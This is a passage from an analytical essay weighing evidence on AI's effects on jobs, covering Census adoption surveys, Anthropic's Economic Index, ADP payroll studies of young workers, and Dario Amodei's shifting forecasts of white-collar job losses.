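AI companies see some of the same limits in their own research. OpenAI's researchers write code faster and run more experiments than before, but the company warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much. People there still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. At Anthropic, the gains seem to go beyond writing more code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with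 a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In ordinary software companies, the remaining bottlenecks are reviewing code and deciding what to build. Both usually require experience, so they may protect experienced developers more than beginners. A company that already has more code than its staff can review has little reason to hire a beginner to write more, unless it is willing to train that person as a reviewer.

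## Data on AI use, employment and pay

Whether companies have stopped hiring beginners depends partly on how many use AI. Amodei expects slow adoption to delay AI's effect on jobs only briefly. Official surveys measure how fast companies are adopting AI.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

The main official source on AI use by US businesses is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). In September 2023, 3.7% of businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025, the share was about 10%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026).

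In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, so figures from before and after that change are not comparable. On the broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The bureau then changed the wording again because of a presidential order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name seems to have made little difference, since the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%.

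Before that last change, the share grew by about 7 percentage points in ten and a half months. If it kept rising by the same number of points each month, half of US firms would use AI by late 2029. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a constant rate. On such a curve, half would use AI by the end of 2028. Both dates are extrapolated from less than a year of data, but they fall before Amodei's five years end in May 2030 or January 2031.

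Firms' plans have so far predicted their AI use fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June matched those plans. More recently, firms have adopted AI slightly faster than they expected. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20 to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. By November 1, 25% were using it.

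The share of firms using AI understates the share of workers it reaches, because large firms are more likely to use it. In Willison's chart of Census data to October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. Surveys of individuals give still higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) estimates that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025.

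These surveys show how many firms use AI but not how much they use it, since a firm counts as a user even if only one employee asks a chatbot to fix an email. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

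Results were similar for a special set of Census questions that firms answered between November 2025 and February 2026. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% saw no change. Among firms using AI, 44% said it supplemented or improved work an employee already did, while 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do. In that last group, the share of firms where AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Since 18% of firms used AI, about one firm in 800 had handed over a large number of its employees' tasks.

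The slow-diffusion objection looks weak as a prediction about how many firms will use AI, but much stronger as a description of how little of their work AI has taken over so far. The Census answers may also not capture some of the effect Amodei expects. A firm that would have hired five graduates without AI, but hired none, can truthfully report no change in employment. And if startups with few staff take customers from older companies, the older companies may attribute their job cuts to lost sales rather than AI.

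### What people use Claude for

Amodei recommends Anthropic's Economic Index as a way to track displacement. For the index, Anthropic samples people's use of Claude, and Claude matches each anonymized conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found more than 3,000 work tasks in data from November 2025, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service. Correcting software errors alone made up 6%. Computing and mathematical tasks accounted for a third of conversations on Claude.ai and nearly half of the traffic through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

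The index counts a conversation as automation if the user hands Claude a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user learns from Claude, works through the task with it or asks for feedback. A small share of conversations in each month fits neither category. Use on Claude.ai has shifted toward automation at some times and toward augmentation at others.

| Claude.ai conversations | Augmentation | Automation |
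|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

Appel and colleagues think the underlying trend is still toward automation and that the August figure exaggerated its speed. New features that make it easier to work on files with Claude may explain part of the later shift away from automation in chat. Automation dominates businesses' API traffic, and the share of that traffic involving office and administrative tasks rose by 3 percentage points in three months, to 13%. Amodei's 2025 expectation that companies would move toward automation therefore fits business software better than the chat service.

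By the latest edition, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, chat transcripts had become a less complete record of how people used Claude because they increasingly gave it long tasks to do on its own. The economists now also classify what each conversation produces. Explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. The economists also rate how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude work directly with files and programs, than in chat and similar conversations. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of work. A blog post typically took 13 exchanges with Claude in chat, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

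The June data also offer some support for augmentation. When people used Claude for tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations, they took 1.53 times as many turns as people doing tasks from the lowest-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn. Since people did more as Claude did more, Anthropic's economists think this looks more like assistance than displacement.

### What one company's records leave out

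AI use that augments one worker can still displace another. A manager who drafts a report with Claude and revises it line by line is recorded as using AI for augmentation, but if a junior analyst used to write that report, the analyst has lost the work. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in Anthropic's June survey of Claude users, managers made up 23% of the respondents but management tasks made up only 4% of the sessions, so many managers were probably using Claude for work other than managing.

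The records also cover only Claude, not ChatGPT or Gemini, and do not show what happens to a document after Claude writes it or whether the user holds the job associated with the task. A student who asks for help with a contract may add to the count for lawyers. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, cite survey evidence that chat records overstate use for generic activities such as editing and programming, and miss the larger purposes that workers associate with their jobs.

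Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, have used the records to measure observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Theoretical exposure is the share that a language model could do. If a language model could do 15 of an occupation's 20 equally important tasks, and people already use Claude for five, the occupation's theoretical exposure is 75% and its observed exposure is 25%. Observed exposure is more useful for studying what may already have happened to jobs, and theoretical exposure for considering what could happen later.

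Appel and colleagues also calculate a version that weights each task by its importance to the job and by how often Claude succeeds at it. On this measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. They also consider what work would remain if AI took over the tasks people already use it for. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep ticket sales, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiations. Two occupations with the same exposure score could therefore change in opposite ways, with one needing less skill than before and the other more.

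Anthropic's survey asked workers to estimate how much of their work AI can do, but about 30% of the 9,700 respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks that AI can already do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. If these estimates are right, the least experienced workers are the easiest to replace. The experienced workers often gave lower estimates because they thought AI lacked judgment and knowledge of context.

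### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already replacing workers comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable. The 16% estimate compares more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, so a firm that cut all kinds of jobs equally, for example because its sales had fallen, would not affect the result.

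The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026 and uses a simpler calculation. It covers firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure to AI and tracks employment in each by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

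The 19% figure compares how young workers' employment changed in exposed occupations and in the others. It does not mean that a fifth of young people lost their jobs. About 57% of young workers were in exposed occupations in November 2022. For every 100 young workers employed then, there were therefore about six fewer in exposed occupations by June 2026 and about four more in the others, a net loss of two. Some of the gap may come from young people who took a less exposed job instead of an exposed one. Each of them widens the gap twice, by lowering one total and raising the other. Still, the number of young workers fell by 2%, while employment in every older age group grew, by up to 11%.

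Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. This pattern fits well with the sequence Axios described in 2025, in which employers stop opening and refilling positions before they lay anyone off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement across the whole workforce. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

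Combining the payroll data with the Economic Index gives the strongest hint that AI is involved. An occupation whose automation score was one standard deviation higher lost about 10% more of its workers aged 22 to 25, and about 4% more of those aged 26 to 30. The effect on workers over 30 was small. In occupations where people mainly used Claude for augmentation, young workers' employment did not fall in the same way, and workers over 40 did slightly better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books, which is most of what a graduate has to offer, more easily than knowledge gained from practice.

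### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

Interest rates started to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and could have reduced hiring over the same period. Companies, especially in technology, also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have cut back later because they had hired too many people. A tax change that took effect in 2022 made programmers more expensive by stopping firms from deducting research and software development costs immediately.

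Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by adjusting for each occupation's characteristics. The table shows young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. It covers firms that ADP has observed since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
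| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates do not explain the gap in these data, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the sensitivity measure is based on evidence from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

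To test the overhiring and tax explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations and then technology firms from the sample, and the results barely changed. During the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, then fell about 30. It had returned to its 2018 and 2019 position by November 2022, when a correction should have ended, but about 17 points of the decline came after that. This is good evidence against the claim that firms were only undoing a hiring boom, although it does not rule out a longer slowdown in office work that began before ChatGPT.

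Education is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap. Adjusting for the share of college graduates halves the gap and makes it uncertain whether one exists. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. However, the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, since the work AI does best is often work people learn in college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the figures with and without the adjustment as a range. They also found that the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs was clearest in occupations with few graduates, which is hard to explain by a decline in what graduates know.

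ADP's customers may also differ from the rest of the economy. The American Community Survey, a large Census survey, shows a gap of only 2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, compared with 13 points in ADP's data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree mainly about education, health care and public administration, where changes in how the Census Bureau weights its answers may explain part of the difference. The evidence is therefore among the most consistent for the white-collar industries in Amodei's example. ADP's sample also contains few very small firms, so it could miss young people who found work at startups.

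The 16% figure is less certain than it seemed in 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen summarize the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They write that improving the data left the raw patterns similar but made the comparisons within firms more sensitive to technical choices. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The timing, the age pattern and the link with automation make AI a likely contributor, but it is not known how much of the 19% it explains.

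### Studies that find little effect on jobs

In an essay posted on X in July 2026, McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude had not risen relative to other workers. The essay updated an earlier analysis with newer government data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that McCrory also expected AI to cause no noticeable rise in unemployment over the following year. McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are still very uneven. Every job in the O*NET database includes tasks that Claude does not handle, and people with more expertise get better results from it.

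Lichtenberg takes this as strong evidence against Amodei's idea of a general labor substitute. It shows that AI was not such a substitute in mid-2026, but Amodei had written in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. McCrory and Amodei disagree more clearly about the near future, because McCrory expects the job market to stay calm for at least another year.

Other researchers have also found little disruption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite tracking by Martha Gimbel and others at the Budget Lab at Yale as evidence that employment in exposed jobs has not fallen widely. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, found small effects in Denmark. Danish government registers cover the entire workforce, whereas one payroll company's customers may not be typical.

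Studies that compare AI adopters with non-adopters have a different weakness. Early adopters may have been growing faster anyway, which could hide job losses. Firms may also change their hiring before they adopt AI because they anticipate its effects. And a study published in 2025 does not cover the effects of the agents that companies began using in 2026. These results are still good evidence against large early losses across the workforce, and they are consistent with the payroll study, which also found no such losses.

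Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, report a "6.7% decline in real wage growth" after 2023 in occupations with high exposure to AI, and no detectable change in employment. They used the Economic Index to divide 321 US occupations into high- and low-exposure groups and compared how each group changed after ChatGPT's release, with data from 2015 to 2025. If real wages grew by 1% in the high-exposure group and by 4% in the other, for example, this method would put AI's effect at −3 percentage points.

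The wording is ambiguous, but Edlich and Slok seem to mean that wages ended up 6.7% lower than they would otherwise have been, which would be a large effect for such a short time. They estimate a total loss of $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which is 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. If the growth rate itself had declined by 6.7%, a rate of 2% would have become 1.87%, a barely noticeable change.

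This result is open to doubt because the method assumes that wages in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT. Edlich and Slok's estimated effects are largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at 10.7%, while top earners show no significant effect. AI alone seems unlikely to have cut service workers' pay by a quarter when executives were using it for 1.5 hours a week. The payroll data also show slower growth in real base pay in exposed occupations among people who stayed with the same employer, but the difference was small and appeared at all ages.

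### How hiring, unemployment and pay can disagree

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because employment can fall without layoffs. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts. Each year 30% of them leave or are promoted, and the firm hires 30 replacements. If it starts hiring only 20 a year, it has 90 junior analysts after one year, 83 after two, and eventually 67. The firm has laid off no one, and the 67 may earn as much as before. Average pay may even rise, because fewer analysts are new.

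The people the firm did not hire count as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who works in a restaurant, stays at university or stops looking does not count. The official survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not appear in the unemployment rate of any occupation. McCrory's comparison is therefore well suited to detecting layoffs of experienced workers but could easily miss a shortage of first jobs.

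Even a large rise in unemployment among young graduates would barely change the national unemployment rate. If the rate rose by five percentage points among two million young graduates, 100,000 more people would be unemployed. In a labor force of about 172 million, that would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the national rate.

Pay can rise or fall when a machine takes over part of a job, according to work by David Autor and Neil Thompson that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. If the machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so employers may need fewer people but pay them more. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and pay may fall even if employment does not. By this reasoning, AI would raise property managers' pay and lower travel agents' pay, and an average of the two might show no change. Pay data may also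 show little change because firms rarely cut salaries quickly, and ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which employers can reduce more easily.

Employers' accounts support the idea that hiring changes first. In 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, people described few layoffs but reduced hiring (Anthropic, *Working with AI*, 2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior staff make up a smaller share of the company's technical hires than before. By August, Anthropic's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced, and hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy. This matches the concern that reviewing AI's work favors experienced people. But Anthropic and its customers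 are among the heaviest users of AI, so they may show what other employers will do later, not what most are doing now.

### The latest official figures

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of jobs barely changed, falling by 6,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected an increase of 90,000, and that the government lowered its job estimates for September and October by a total of 78,000.

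Unemployment fell because fewer people were working or looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the labor force shrank by 1 million in a year. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million over the same period, so the number of people with jobs barely changed. If those 1 million people had stayed in the labor force and failed to find work, the rate would still have been about 4.5%. Retirement or lower immigration could explain the decline as well as discouragement could. The number of people who had given up looking because they believed there were no jobs for them fell in November, to 328,000. Hourly wages rose by 3.0% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

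The monthly report gives no separate unemployment rate for recent graduates. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks recent graduates, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite its 2025 figures as one sign of a worsening job market for entry-level workers. For more recent months, the payroll data to June 2026 are more informative about young people in jobs exposed to AI than the national unemployment rate.

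The fastest version of Amodei's 2025 forecast, in which half of entry-level white-collar jobs would disappear within a year, has failed. Unemployment is also far below the 10 to 20% he gave in his interview. But the forecast's five-year limit is more than three years away. The employment shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations grew by four percentage points in eleven months. At that pace it would reach about 36% in May 2030. Even if AI had caused all of that shortfall, it would be less than half, so the effect on jobs would have to speed up considerably for the forecast to come true.

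An unemployment rate of 4% does little to decide between Amodei and his critics. Both could have expected it by now, since he expects the largest effects to follow AI more capable than anything firms were using in 2026. If the decline in junior hiring accelerated as more firms adopted AI, that would support his view well before unemployment rose. If adoption kept growing and the gap in junior hiring stopped widening, his critics would have a much stronger case.

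## Forecasts and surveys about job losses

According to press reports, Amodei softened his forecast of job losses in May 2026 and hardened it again in June, but his own words changed less than the reports suggested.

### What Amodei said after the essay

On May 5, Amodei appeared with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic press briefing in New York. Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox and said that if AI automated 90% of a job, everyone would do the other 10%, which would expand to fill their time and make them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, called this a very different framework from the earlier warnings. Lichtenberg suggested that new evidence might have changed Amodei's mind, or that talk of a bloodbath might have become too damaging while Anthropic was dealing with a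 Pentagon lawsuit and difficult regulatory questions.

Amodei had already used the same 90% and the same paradox in January to describe the middle stage of farming's history, before arguing that AI would go beyond it. In May he gave that stage more weight. He also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that a system's slowest part limits its speed, much as Jones's weak links limit growth. By this reasoning, people keep their jobs only while they are the slowest part, which requires some of AI's weaknesses to last. Amodei doubted in January that they would. He still warned in May that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption".

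In June, Amodei wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant, enduring job loss despite all efforts to prevent it, and said this might be intrinsic to the technology. Lichtenberg described this as a re-escalation, and it does sound bleaker than the May remarks. But it is arguably milder than the January essay, in which Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the usual pattern of disruption and recovery. The comparison is inexact because an unusually painful transition that ended in full employment might also break that pattern. The June essay gives no figure for lost jobs or unemployment.

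Amodei's reasons also shifted slightly. In January he wrote that speed alone does not prevent an eventual recovery, but in a footnote to the June essay he writes that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons paradox and comparative advantage. His case for lasting job loss still depends mainly on how much of human cognition AI can replicate. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) is more cautious than Amodei, saying only that some displacement may be intrinsic to the technology and that the company cannot say how much.

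In a December 6 post on X, Amodei opposed a pause in AI development by the US industry alone, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thought China was very unlikely to join a global pause but wanted to try for one, because it could give safety researchers at least another year or two. His argument was about building new models and did not involve jobs.

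Other reports have Amodei citing jobs as a reason to slow the deployment of AI in the economy. A Chinese financial news item, 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), paraphrases him as saying that deployment may need to slow because of the risk to employment. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) has him saying that employment risks may constrain the speed of US deployment. The first is close to a recommendation, while the second could be a prediction that worries about jobs will hold AI back. Neither report quotes him directly on this point.

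If Amodei meant slower deployment as a recommendation, it goes further than his earlier positions. In January he treated slow adoption mainly as an objection to his forecast, though he welcomed any extra time. In June he wanted governments to slow job loss by giving employers incentives to keep staff. Slowing deployment would mean holding back sales of his own company's product.

### How to score the forecast

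The five years in Amodei's 2025 forecast end in May 2030. To score it, we need to define entry-level jobs. About 165 million Americans have jobs, some 103 million of them in the management, professional, sales and office occupations that Anthropic's economists call cognitive. A narrow definition covers people in the first three years of a 40-year working life, or 7.5% of these workers if they are spread evenly across those 40 years, while a broad one covers the most junior fifth of positions.

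| Definition | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Half of them | Unemployment rate if nobody finds other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three years of a career | 7.7 million | 3.9 million | 6.2% |
| Most junior fifth of positions | 20.6 million | 10.3 million | 10.0% |

The last column starts from November's unemployment rate of 4.0% and assumes that everyone without a job keeps looking for one. Even then, only the broad definition reaches the bottom of Amodei's range of 10 to 20%. Under that definition, unemployment would be 7% if half of the displaced workers found other work. If all of them stopped looking instead, it would be only about 4.3%, because the official rate doesn't count people who aren't looking for work.

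For unemployment to reach 20%, about 27.5 million more people would have to be looking for work. That is more than all the entry-level jobs under the broad definition, so experienced or non-office workers would have to lose their jobs too. Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs could therefore come true even if his prediction about unemployment did not.

It also matters whether a forecast is about AI "eliminating" jobs or "disrupting" them. Suppose a bank has 100 junior analysts who build spreadsheets, and five years later it has 100 who check spreadsheets made by AI. AI has disrupted all of these jobs and eliminated none. If the bank has only 50 analysts left, it has eliminated half of the jobs, which we can check by counting. To measure disruption, we would have to decide how much of a job must change, and the January essay sets no threshold. The forecast may already have come true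 if using a chatbot every day is enough, but it probably hasn't if AI has to do most of the job.

Even a count would need a comparison, because a recession or fewer graduates could also reduce junior employment. A reasonable test would adjust for the number of young people and compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, as the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues does. It would also have to account for young people who moved between the two groups of occupations.

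The word "could" also makes Amodei's forecast difficult to evaluate. Forecasters often use the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80% chance that half of the jobs would disappear scores 0.64 if they do not, and someone who gave a 20% chance scores 0.04. Amodei gave no probability, so we could not tell in 2030 how wrong he had been. Moll's bet on explosive growth is much easier to judge because it specifies a statistic, a threshold and a date, and the stakes imply a probability.

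We can still start to test Amodei's forecast before 2030. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that an exponential trend seems very slow, speeds up a little and then "just zooms past you", as Fortune (2026) reported. Suppose job losses doubled every year and reached 50% in May 2030. They would be 25% in May 2029, 12.5% in May 2028 and only about 5% in December 2026, which would be hard to distinguish from other changes in the labor market. If losses followed this pattern, the lack of large job losses so far would be weak evidence against his forecast. But if fewer than a tenth of the jobs had been lost by May 2028, losses would have to grow more than fivefold in the last two years to reach 50%.

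On this path, McCrory could be right in forecasting that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment by July 2027, and Amodei could still be right about 2030. About 7% of entry-level white-collar jobs would be gone by July 2027. Even under the broad definition, and if nobody found other work, that would add only about 0.8 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

Amodei's forecast could also prove wrong partly because people act on it. He wrote in June that he had warned about displacement to give governments and companies the best chance to adapt. If they slow deployment or pay employers to keep junior staff, the jobs may survive. It would be fairer to forecast how many jobs would disappear if governments and AI companies did nothing to prevent the losses.

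### What other people expect

Amodei's May remarks drew on Torsten Slok, the Apollo economist who co-wrote the study of wages in exposed occupations. In a note that Fortune (2026) quoted in April, Slok compared AI to the steam engine, which made coal use more efficient and led Britain to burn more coal. He wrote that the same was happening with legal, consulting and financial services as they became cheaper. These are the three fields in which Amodei expects junior staff to have no other jobs to move to, so the two disagree.

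Slok's prediction about sales could come true without protecting any jobs. For all lawyers to stay employed, sales would have to grow as fast as lawyers' productivity, and AI would have to leave lawyers something to do. Slok's study found no detectable change in employment, although he expects an increase and Amodei fears a collapse. A rise in total employment could also hide losses among beginners. Lichtenberg points out that partners at large law firms could gain while first-year associates lost their document review work.

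In a shorter-term forecast, reported by Fortune in January, Goldman Sachs economist David Mericle expected net job losses in the industries most exposed to AI to "increase meaningfully" during 2026. The forecast has a clear end date but no number, so people could disagree about whether a small increase confirmed it. It also concerns whole industries, while the clearest losses in the payroll data to June 2026 are among young workers.

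Fortune reported that chief executives at Davos in January were split on how severe AI job losses would be, and that they expected them to come more slowly than Amodei did. Four months later, Dimon said at the New York briefing that capitalism is very good at recreating jobs, though not always in a town that loses its factory. Executives know their own hiring plans, so their views carry some weight for the next year or two, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2030. Those who attend Davos also mostly run very large companies.

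NPR reports that in an Anthropic survey of nearly 11,000 people, the average respondent expected AI to significantly boost productivity and growth, but also to cause substantial disruption for workers in fields sensitive to AI. Respondents may have disagreed strongly with one another. For example, if half expected no job losses and half expected a fifth of jobs to go, the average would be a tenth, which nobody had predicted. Like Amodei's wording in January, "disruption" can also mean anything from new software to unemployment.

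Anthropic's economists told NPR that AI experts tend to expect the technology to spread faster than economists do. AI experts know more about what future models may be able to do, while economists know more about how long firms take to reorganize. Averaging their forecasts would not combine this knowledge properly if the AI experts underestimated the delays and the economists underestimated the models' abilities.

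Surveys of expectations are most useful when people describe their own plans. For example, US firms' plans to use AI have been a good guide to their later use. No survey has a comparable record of predicting AI's effect on total employment, partly because people have never lived through the arrival of a general substitute for human labor. Agreement among thousands of respondents would not make up for this, since they may all be relying on the same news reports or the same history of employment recovering after automation.

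The wording of a question also matters, because forecasts of what AI can do, how widely firms will use it and how many people will have jobs can differ greatly without contradicting each other. Many Claude users in Anthropic's June survey expected AI to be able to do most of their tasks within a year, but they were predicting only its ability. Someone could agree with them and still expect to keep their job because their employer is slow to change, the law requires a person to sign the documents, or demand for their work grows.

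Expectations about AI can also affect hiring directly. Axios reported in 2025 that companies were privately discussing whether to pause job openings until they knew if AI could do the work better. Axios asks its own managers to explain why AI won't be doing a job before it approves a new position. An employer who believes Amodei may stop hiring juniors before AI can replace them. Some of the recent decline in junior hiring could come from this belief, and that part of the decline might reverse if AI fell short of employers' expectations.

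### Who gains from a dramatic forecast

AI executives who predict mass job losses are also describing how much work their products could do. An employer who hears that AI can replace half the junior staff has a reason to buy it, and an investor has a reason to expect large profits. Amodei gave Axios his 2025 warning after a day on stage promoting Claude's abilities. Quartz wrote that the January essay "also reads as a positioning statement".

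Amodei replies that his warnings invite taxes and regulation. In the 2025 interview, he suggested that AI companies might pay about 3% of their revenue to the government, and said this was "obviously" not in his economic interest. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, June 2026) reported that Anthropic was also investing an initial $200 million in research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

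This reply is weaker than it sounds. A 3% tax on revenue would cost Anthropic nothing overall if the publicity raised its revenue by 3.1%, leaving aside the cost of serving the extra customers. Competitors would pay the tax too, so it would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Proposing a tax costs nothing until a government adopts it, and $200 million is a small sum for a company that investors valued at $1.5 trillion five months later. A large company can even use regulation to its advantage if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, a strategy known as regulatory capture. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for slowing AI development to reduce risks*, Amodei says that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

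But the claim that gloomy forecasts are good for business doesn't easily explain why AI leaders reportedly changed their tone before their companies went public. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites Business Insider as saying that AI leaders, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, had shifted from warning about disruption to discussing how workers and society could share the gains, because their companies were preparing stock market listings. If frightening forecasts reliably attracted investors, the leaders would have had reason to make more of them at that point.

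The incentive probably depends on the audience. Employers may pay for software that replaces staff, but staff vote, and a company they blame for unemployment may face hostile laws. Amodei raised the possibility of enduring job loss in June, before Anthropic's listing, and brought up job risks again less than three weeks after the listing. He kept returning to the subject while the incentives changed, which is moderate evidence that he believes what he says but not evidence that he is right.

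Amodei's commercial interest matters most where outsiders have to take his word, such as on how quickly Anthropic's unreleased models are improving. It matters much less for his argument that finance, consulting and law need similar abilities, because anyone can test that. The executives who expect slower losses also have interests, since a company planning to cut jobs has good reason not to alarm its staff. Axios wrote in 2025 that chief executives were afraid to talk about the subject.

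## Figures on wealth concentration and its political effects

Amodei's claims about wealth are easier to check than his job forecast, because several of them concern the past or the present. He writes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2% of US GDP, which would now be about $600 billion, and that Elon Musk, the richest person alive, had roughly $700 billion in January 2026. He concludes that wealth concentration was already unprecedented before AI had much effect on the economy.

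### Rockefeller's fortune and Musk's

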